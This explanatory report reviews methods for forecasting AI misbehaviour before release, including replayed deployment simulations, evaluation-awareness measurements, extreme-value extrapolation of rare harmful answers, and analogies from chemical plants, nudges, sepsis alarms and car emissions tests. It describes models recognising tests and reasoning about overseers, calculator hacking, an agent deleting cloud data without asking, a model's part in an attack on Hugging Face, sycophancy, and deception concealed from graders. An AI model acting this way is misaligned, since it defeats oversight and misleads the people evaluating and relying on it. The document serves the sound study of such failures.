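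Williams and colleagues registered their first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April. The new forecasts were not strictly made before release, but the outcomes could not have influenced them because the team first looked at the real rates on 21 April. The team then corrected two mistakes in the rival forecasts, which made both rivals stronger.

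| Version | Better than no change | p | Better than challenging prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 11 of 20 behaviours | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| After release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The forecasts OpenAI actually had before release did not significantly beat either rival method. The researchers say the final comparison with challenging prompts should not count as a confirmed result, although its p-value is below 0.05. The method based on challenging prompts was also fairly weak. To turn its scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each behaviour to just three earlier models.

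### Where the errors came from

A forecast from simulation can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people's requests change after the release. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations from after the release. Any difference between this result and the real rate must come from the simulation or from chance. They compared the same result with the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, to find the effect of the changed requests.

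Suppose the real rate is 20 per 100,000. Replaying the new model's conversations gives 10, and replaying the old model's conversations gives 12. The simulation halves the rate, and using older requests raises it by a fifth. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 12 is closer to the real rate than it would be with the simulation error alone.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from that which serves ChatGPT. They have since corrected this. The remaining difficulty is simulating tools such as web search, whose results change from day to day.

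Requests also change over time. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though OpenAI also changed its standing instructions during those weeks. The most recent conversations may therefore be the best to replay. OpenAI gave a similar warning about drift with its estimates for GPT-5.5.

Improving the simulation can make earlier forecasts harder to check. In its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI says it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because the simulation had changed too much. It did rerun GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, and found that the simulation alone produced a median error of a factor of 1.5.

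### Evaluation awareness in tests and in use

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They gave finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's original reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", their term for any thoughts about how its overseers work.

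| Source | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The ordinary tests are almost always recognisable, mostly from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file with a certain name. The simulated conversations look as natural as real ones because everything up to the last reply is real. The detector mistook 5% of real conversations for tests, and most of these came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

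The first column shows what a model can work out when asked. The other columns are closer to what comes up in its reasoning unprompted, and they vary widely between tests. One test, on sabotaging a safety evaluation, supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming samples. The reasoning mentioned a test in 44% of those samples, which accounts for nearly all of the 26.8%. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, the reasoning never mentioned a test.

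These results are for one model in chat. OpenAI still listed evaluation awareness as one limitation of its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra. A more capable model might also notice that an older model wrote the earlier replies in a simulated conversation.

### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on other systems. If an agent deletes a file, the file must be missing in later steps, and letting an untested model delete real files is risky. OpenAI therefore uses a second model to simulate the results of the agent's actions. It tested this method on about 120,000 Codex sessions by its employees.

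The invented results were unconvincing at first. A third model, asked to pick the real session from a real and a simulated one, chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool results and read-only access to some services. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 42%.

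These forecasts show some sign of working. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored the model's real internal use. But the simulation drew partly on sessions with an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was not entirely a forecast. For Astra, the simulation showed about half as many serious flags as for Sol, but OpenAI's safety overview, published on the day of release, gives no rate from real use for comparison.

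### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't replay private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the rates of 19 behaviours in those replies with the rates in real use.

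About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this imprecise can't show whether a problem has doubled, but they can separate common problems from rare ones. Williams and colleagues, who used three of the models, found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

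The forecast errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents as for the other behaviours. The six include fabricating facts, lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. A few very large misses probably account for much of this difference, since 95% of all the forecasts were within a factor of 11. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations contain at most two messages from the user, so they bear little resemblance to long agent sessions. The comparison between the two groups of behaviours used ChatGPT traffic, and the errors could be larger still for a product such as Codex.

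Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Without it, the average error for the misalignment behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to recognise from an answer alone, roughly tripled.

WildChat has also been used to forecast a safeguard's behaviour. Anthropic calibrated two constitutional classifiers on it, and their refusal rates in production differed from the WildChat rate by factors of 1.4 and 2.6, close to the average error that Williams and colleagues found for forecasts of misbehaviour.

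Because anyone can use the data, it also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 found anything misaligned in their replies. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, the automated auditor, the two rankings were almost identical. Ordinary chats may reveal something about behaviour in high-stakes situations, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

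### What a sample of 100,000 can reveal

If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each reply, the chance of seeing it at least once in N replies is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For a 95% chance, p has to be about 3 ÷ N, or 3 in 100,000 for a sample of 100,000. The table compares this with a hypothetical service that writes a billion replies a day.

| True rate | Chance of at least one case in 100,000 replies | Cases per day in use |
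|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 100 |

A sample with no cases is therefore compatible with up to 30,000 cases a day. Finding a single case is hardly more informative, since the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000. Small counts are also poor evidence of improvement. If one model produces ten cases and its successor five, chance could easily explain the difference.

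Finding a new kind of misbehaviour is harder still, because somebody has to notice it. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kind. They conclude that any new kind was likely to occur in no more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations, assuming their search would find anything that appeared at least ten times. The main evidence for that assumption is calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Their search of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have found it before release, but they ran that search after the release, and the behaviour was fairly common.

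### Extrapolating to behaviour too rare to see

Developers could try to predict rare failures from a model's probability of failing, even if it never fails in testing. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in a test may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, estimate this probability for each request in a small test, then extrapolate from the riskiest requests to those that a larger number of users would send.

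Let q(n) be the level of risk that only one request in n exceeds. For many kinds of distribution, extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) implies a straight-line relation among the riskiest requests:

ln(1/n) = a × s + b, where s = −ln(−ln q(n))

Here a is negative. Rearranging gives a power law:

−ln q(n) = c × n^(−k)

with k = −1/a and c = e^(b/a). Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extend it to larger n.

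For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1% have at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. If q is the minimum chance among the riskiest 1 in n requests, then −ln q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, when n grows from 100 to 1,000. The method assumes that −ln q falls by another third each time n grows tenfold.

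| One request in | −ln q | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance, then used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the results for large sets. For comparison, they fitted a simple bell curve to all the requests in the test. The table gives the average error as a factor.

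| What they forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the most dangerous request | 50 | 250 |
| Share of requests above a set risk | 6–7 | 2,000–11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (tests of 1,000) | 20 | 320 |

A 50-fold error is large, but many of these probabilities were so small that it would hardly affect a decision. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. For the most dangerous request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it usually erred on the side of caution.

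The forecasts assume that requests in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, which excludes attackers who learn from their failures. They also assume that the ten riskiest requests are extreme enough for the straight line to hold. Jones and colleagues could check extrapolations of at most a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 requests to a billion would be a millionfold. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer takes many samples. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku used repeated sampling, and its forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

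Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration:

estimated risk = average of (probability under real model ÷ probability under altered model) × harmful

where "harmful" is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If 10% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the real model is a thousand times less likely to write each of them, the risk is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition, but it requires access to the model's weights.

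Their results also show how much testing each request only once can miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely next word. With 10,000 random attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Small changes in wording also mattered. For one request, a paraphrase with the same meaning raised Phi-4's estimated risk of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A forecast from a few hand-picked requests could therefore be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

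For models without public weights, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, split a rare event into steps. For example, they find the most extreme tenth of responses, then search near the prompts that caused them for the most extreme tenth of those, and repeat. Four such steps reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. They used this method to measure the probability that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write absurdly long answers. But they generate the prompts artificially, and warn that the probabilities do not estimate how often something will happen in use.

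### Company goals as forecasts

Companies also announce what their safety research will achieve by a certain date. When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it said it aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. That month Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the 20% of computing power it was promised. The deadline is July 2027, but there is no agreed test of whether anyone has solved the "core technical challenges".

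Anthropic's goal for interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, is somewhat easier to check. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Researchers can measure the share of hidden faults that investigators find. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with deliberately altered models, and tools that read the models' internals helped little overall. A fair test would require a list of real problems that investigators hadn't seen and a definition of "reliably" set before the deadline.

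A goal is also not quite a prediction, because companies set ambitious targets partly to attract staff and direct their work. Neither company attached a probability to its target. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was badly wrong, but it was specific enough for the researchers to find out why.

### Failures that these methods cannot forecast

Replaying old conversations can't show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. The extrapolation methods have the same weakness, since they assume that future requests resemble past ones.

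Some failures also occur outside the traffic that developers replay. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack on Hugging Face, and the simulation had shown that it was more likely to exceed its instructions. But the attack began in a cybersecurity test where hundreds of agents worked together, a situation that would not have appeared in ChatGPT conversations or employees' coding sessions.

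The simulation also cannot detect harm that builds up over weeks, because it covers only a single reply. It might have detected the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, whose flattery was visible in individual replies, but only if someone had been looking for it. Sycophancy was not among the 20 behaviours in the GPT-5.4 test.

Hidden deception is the hardest case. The graders for misalignment rely on the model's reasoning, which OpenAI found harder to monitor in Astra than in Sol. If a model conceals its intentions well enough, the graders will miss the deception both before and after release. The two rates would then agree, and the forecast would appear accurate.

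## What do other technologies show about the step from trial to wide use?

AI developers have compared forecasts of a model's behaviour with the outcome for only a few releases. Some other fields have much longer records, and in four of them researchers measured the difference between forecast and outcome well enough to trace much of it to a cause: new technology in chemical plants, selective publication in public policy, a poor definition of the disease in hospital software, and a fixed official test for cars.

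### First-of-a-kind chemical plants

A company planning a chemical plant estimates the cost several times, from the research stage until the detailed engineering is complete. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a study from the American research institute RAND, compares 106 of these estimates with the plants' final costs. It uses confidential data from 34 firms on 44 plants, most of which had at least one process step that was new to commercial use.

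Planners normally expected estimates from the research stage to be no more than 40% above or below the final cost, but these estimates averaged 49% of it. Estimates from the end of engineering averaged 93%. Both averages already exclude the effects of outside events such as inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather. These events caused only about a quarter of the underestimation, though many people in the industry blamed them for it.

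The researchers then looked for warning signs that a planner could have seen early. Their best equation was

estimate ÷ final cost = 1.12 − 0.0030N − 0.021I − 0.011S + 0.0011D − 0.040V

- N is the percentage of the estimated cost that pays for technology new to commercial use.
- I is the amount of trouble that impurities caused during development, from 0 to 5.
- S is the number of linked process steps.
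- D is the percentage of three minor cost items that the estimate includes, a rough sign of how detailed it is.
- V is the vagueness of the plans for the site and the engineering, from 2 to 8. Its coefficient is 0.064 instead of 0.040 if the process is still in research and development.

New technology also reduced output. Firms usually assumed that a plant would produce 85–95% of its design capacity, but 22 of 43 plants produced less than 85% in the second half of their first year. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94%, while the others averaged 66%. The number of new steps predicted output better than the share of spending that went to them. Each step in these plants feeds the next, so a cheap unit can stop production as easily as an expensive one.

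Plants that processed solids averaged 49% of capacity, compared with 84% for those that processed liquids or gases. Engineers of the solids plants could base only about a quarter of their equations for heat and material flows on experience with existing plants, compared with nearly 70% for liquids and gases, and had to work out the rest from theory.

Some firms had built pilot plants first, but Merrow and colleagues found no relation between having a pilot plant and either cost or output, though missing data weakened that test. Their cost equation explains 83% of the variation, but they chose it after trying many alternatives and never tested it on other plants, so it may fit them less well. Engineers rated the development problems after the plants were finished, so they may have remembered more trouble at the ones that failed. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact coefficients,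 and the researchers advised firms to fit an equation to their own projects.

### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge changes how a choice is presented, for example through a reminder or a simpler letter, without banning any option or altering financial incentives much. After promising academic studies, governments set up "nudge units" to use nudges on a large scale. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared randomised trials published in academic journals with trials run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States.

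| | Academic journals | Two nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Participants | 505,337 | Over 23 million |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average increase in the share of people who acted | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

The units kept a record of every trial, 87% of which had never appeared in an academic paper. In the journals, by contrast, results that just reached statistical significance were over four times as common as those that just missed it. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that researchers wrote up and published only about one in ten trials without a significant result.

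This matters more when trials are small. A typical journal trial could reliably detect an effect of 6.3 points or more. If the true effect was 1.4 points, the result of such a trial would be statistically significant only if the measured effect was at least 4.4 points, about three times the true effect. For a typical trial run by the units, that threshold was below 0.6 points.

In a 2020 version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos concluded that selective publication could account for the whole difference between 8.7 and 1.4 points. They lowered that share to about 70% in the published version. Most of the rest came from the kinds of nudge used, because academics more often dealt with people face to face, while the units mostly sent letters and emails. Academic involvement itself did not increase the effect, since the units' trials with academics on the team averaged only 1.0 points.

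The units did not repeat the journals' experiments, so the two averages do not measure the announced and delivered performance of the same techniques. But they show that a reader of the journals could badly overestimate the effect of a typical nudge. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the units' average effect, the median forecast was 4 points. Among people who practised nudging, it was 1.95, much closer to the actual 1.4. Even an effect that small may be well worth having, because an extra letter or email costs almost nothing.

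### Two versions of a sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells software for hospital records, developed a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before outsiders had properly tested it.

Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. The model flagged 18% of patients but caught only 33% of sepsis cases. Flagging the same number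 of patients at random would have caught 18%. An alarm could help most with sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, but the patients in this group whom the model identified made up only 7% of all sepsis patients.

The problem was how Epic defined a correct prediction, not its sample, which Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* puts at 405,000 patient encounters. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. A model can do well on that definition by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. Singh and his colleagues used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after doctors had acted. He thought Epic had measured something less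 useful, not that it had miscalculated.

The sepsis model's performance varied across hospitals, so one hospital system's result does not show how it did elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside studies of the first version with AUCs ranging from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses.

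Sometimes a technology does as well as its developers forecast, or better. The cost of solar power fell much faster than most energy forecasters had expected. The second version of the sepsis model also met its forecast. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, let each hospital adjust it using local records, and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 at four health systems, with 227,091 patient encounters in total. On the same patients, the old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Epic changed the algorithm as well as the definition and the training, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

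The alarms were hard to use despite the model's good AUC. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To find one case that would begin within 12 hours, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. Following Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there, not 60%.

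### Cars built for a test

Carmakers in Europe measure fuel consumption in a laboratory test, and regulators use the results to set limits on carbon dioxide emissions. In *From Laboratory to Road* (2016), the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared the official figures with drivers' own records. It found that cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015.

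Carmakers could produce this result without breaking any rules. ICCT's *From laboratory to road* (2014) explains that the test was not designed to measure average fuel use, and that manufacturers appeared to be taking advantage of the leeway it allowed. Under the rules, manufacturers benefited from a low test result whether or not drivers saved fuel, and they had years to learn how to get one.

The European Union introduced a more realistic car emissions test in 2017. ICCT (2015) had predicted that this would roughly halve the difference between official and on-road emissions but might open new loopholes. For 2018, ICCT found a difference of 33% under the old test and 8% under the new one. Because both figures are for the same year, the improvement came from the test and not from better cars. By 2022, official emissions had fallen by another 7.3% but on-road emissions by only 2.3%, which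 raised the difference from 8% to about 14%. *Real world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger cars* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025), which analysed fuel-card records, also found the difference growing again from 2022 for petrol and diesel cars.

Published figures can closely match performance in wide use. The fuel economy figures shown to American buyers were very close to the average in real use, according to an ICCT statement in Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* (2017).

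### Forecasting from comparable projects

Planners can use records like these to correct a new estimate. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed a method for this, called reference-class forecasting, from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on human judgement. The planner starts with a group of comparable finished projects rather than the details of the new one, measures how far their results differed from the estimates, and adjusts the new estimate by the same proportion. The spread of past results shows how much margin to add.

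The table applies three reference classes from RAND's data to a hypothetical $100 million cost estimate for a chemical plant. The central forecast is $100 million divided by the average ratio of estimate to final cost. The last column is based on the assumption that these ratios follow a bell curve.

| Reference class | Estimates in class | Average share of final cost | Central forecast | Budget with an 80% chance of being enough |
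|---|---|---|---|---|
| All estimates | 106 | 78% | $128 million | $162 million |
| Made during research | 7 | 49% | $204 million | $337 million |
| Made after detailed engineering | 24 | 93% | $108 million | $116 million |

The right class depends on the plant's technology as well as its stage of development. Suppose two plants are each estimated at $100 million, with six steps, equally vague plans (V = 6) and one of the three minor cost items included. If the first uses only proven technology and had no trouble with impurities, RAND's equation gives a ratio of estimated to final cost of 0.85, or a final cost of $118 million. If the second is still in research, spends half its budget on new technology and has an impurity score of 3, the ratio is 0.50 and the final cost is about $200 million. A planner who wants a lower forecast for the second plant can get one by classifying it as a standard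 project.

A narrow class resembles the new project more closely but contains fewer cases, and seven research-stage estimates are a weak basis for a $337 million budget.

The shortage is much worse for AI safety techniques. Suppose a developer announces that a training method reduced deception by 80% in tests. The table shows that figure scaled by the ratio of delivered to announced performance in three earlier AI cases and, for contrast, in the nudge trials.

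| Comparison | Announced | Delivered | Forecast for the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's training against sycophancy | 64% reduction | 69% reduction, free users | 86% reduction |
| GPT-5's training against deception | 79% reduction, average of three tests | 56% reduction | 57% reduction |
| EM posterior on Claude Sonnet 4 | PGR of 0.78 | Gain within noise | About none |
| Nudges | 8.7 points | 1.4 points | 13% reduction |

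The answers range from almost no reduction to a larger one than the developer announced. The second row looks like the closest match because it concerns the same behaviour. However, it is one case from one company, and other differences between the two models may have contributed to the reduction. Scaling the announced figure is also crude, since the first row's ratio would turn a reduction of 95% into an impossible 102%. Three cases are enough to show a developer that the result may shift, but they can't provide the distribution that Flyvbjerg's method needs. The forecast errors from OpenAI's deployment simulation are closer to such a distribution, though they concern whole models and not single techniques.

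### Which causes carry over to AI?

The sepsis case is the closest parallel to AI oversight. Anthropic measured auto mode's miss rate on overeager actions that somebody had already noticed, and OpenAI measured its code reviewer's recall on bugs that an earlier reviewer had found. Both figures, like Epic's, partly measure agreement with an existing overseer. Results in both fields also depend on the unit counted. At Michigan, the second sepsis model had an AUC of 0.82 for whole hospital stays but 0.75 when each score was judged against the next four hours. A monitor of AI agents can look better or worse depending on whether its developers count sessions or actions.

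Selective publication almost certainly affects AI research too, but the 70% figure can't be applied to it. That figure depends on how small the trials were and how many failures went unpublished, and AI developers have no public archive like the nudge units' records. They do publish some failures, including Anthropic's trial on Sonnet 4.

AI benchmarks can become targets as the fuel test did, and probably faster, since developers train new models every few months. The car industry also has a precedent for evaluation awareness. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Unlike that software, which engineers designed to detect tests, a language model can learn to do so without anyone intending it.

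The lesson from chemical plants applies only partly to AI oversight. New steps in a plant form a chain, so adding one usually makes the plant less reliable. Four steps that each work 90% of the time will all be working only 66% of the time. Some AI oversight is also a chain, from coverage through recall to response. But a developer can add safeguards that back each other up. Four independent safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.01%. That figure would be higher if the safeguards tended to miss the same attacks, but adding a safeguard does not necessarily make the system less reliable.

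AI also differs from all four cases in how quickly the product and its opponents change:

- A chemical plant may run for 20 years, while the measured rate of deception in ChatGPT's traffic rose and fell again within three versions of GPT-5. The same turnover lets comparisons accumulate faster than RAND's, which covered 15 years of construction.
- Sepsis does not change its symptoms to avoid an alarm, but attackers do change their methods.
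- AI developers can run the same automated grader on conversations before and after a release. RAND had to ask 34 firms to search their files.

Ease of measurement is an advantage for AI, but only for what a grader can recognise. A meter records all the fuel a car burns, whether or not the driver notices, but no comparable instrument exists for deception that a monitor misses.

### Rules for reporting real results

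The nudge units used the simplest remedy for selective publication, which was to record each trial's plan and results whether or not the nudge worked. They also used large samples. DellaVigna and Linos found no jump in the number of their results at the threshold of significance, the sign of selection they had seen in the journals. When academics later wrote up 16 of the 126 trials as papers, significant results were over-represented again, so the complete record had prevented the bias.

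The European Union made carmakers report how much fuel their cars use on the road. New cars carry meters that record fuel use, and manufacturers have collected the data since 2021 and national governments since 2023, according to the European Environment Agency. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2026) used this data from about 8 million cars. Earlier ICCT work relied on drivers who chose to record their fuel use on a website.

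Even this law did not require meters in most vans until 2022, so the European Commission left vans out of its first analysis, according to EU Monitor. For cars, the Commission found that petrol models emitted 23.7% more than their official figures and diesels 18.1% more, according to CarExpert's *The green tech thats more than three times dirtier*. Both figures are higher than the roughly 14% implied by ICCT's website data for 2022. Measurements of delivered performance can therefore disagree, even for something as easy to define as fuel use.

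Plug-in hybrids show that reporting alone does not fix a bad test. These cars run on a battery or on fuel, and their official emissions figure depends on an assumption about how much people drive on electricity. Transport & Environment, which campaigns for cleaner transport, calls that assumption overly optimistic in *Real-world CO₂ emissions of PHEVs*. Cars registered in 2023 emitted 138 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on the road, compared with an official figure of 28. For 2024 the figures were 145 and 24, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. The gap has widened every year since monitoring began, according to Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*.

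The road data gave regulators a reason to change the assumption. The European Union planned a first correction for newly registered cars in 2025 and a second in 2027, which carmakers want it to cancel. The Government of the Netherlands expects the new calculation to reduce the difference. For AI, the equivalent of the meters would be a requirement that developers publish rates measured in production for every release. The equivalent of the correction would be a duty to change a pre-release test when those rates contradict its results.
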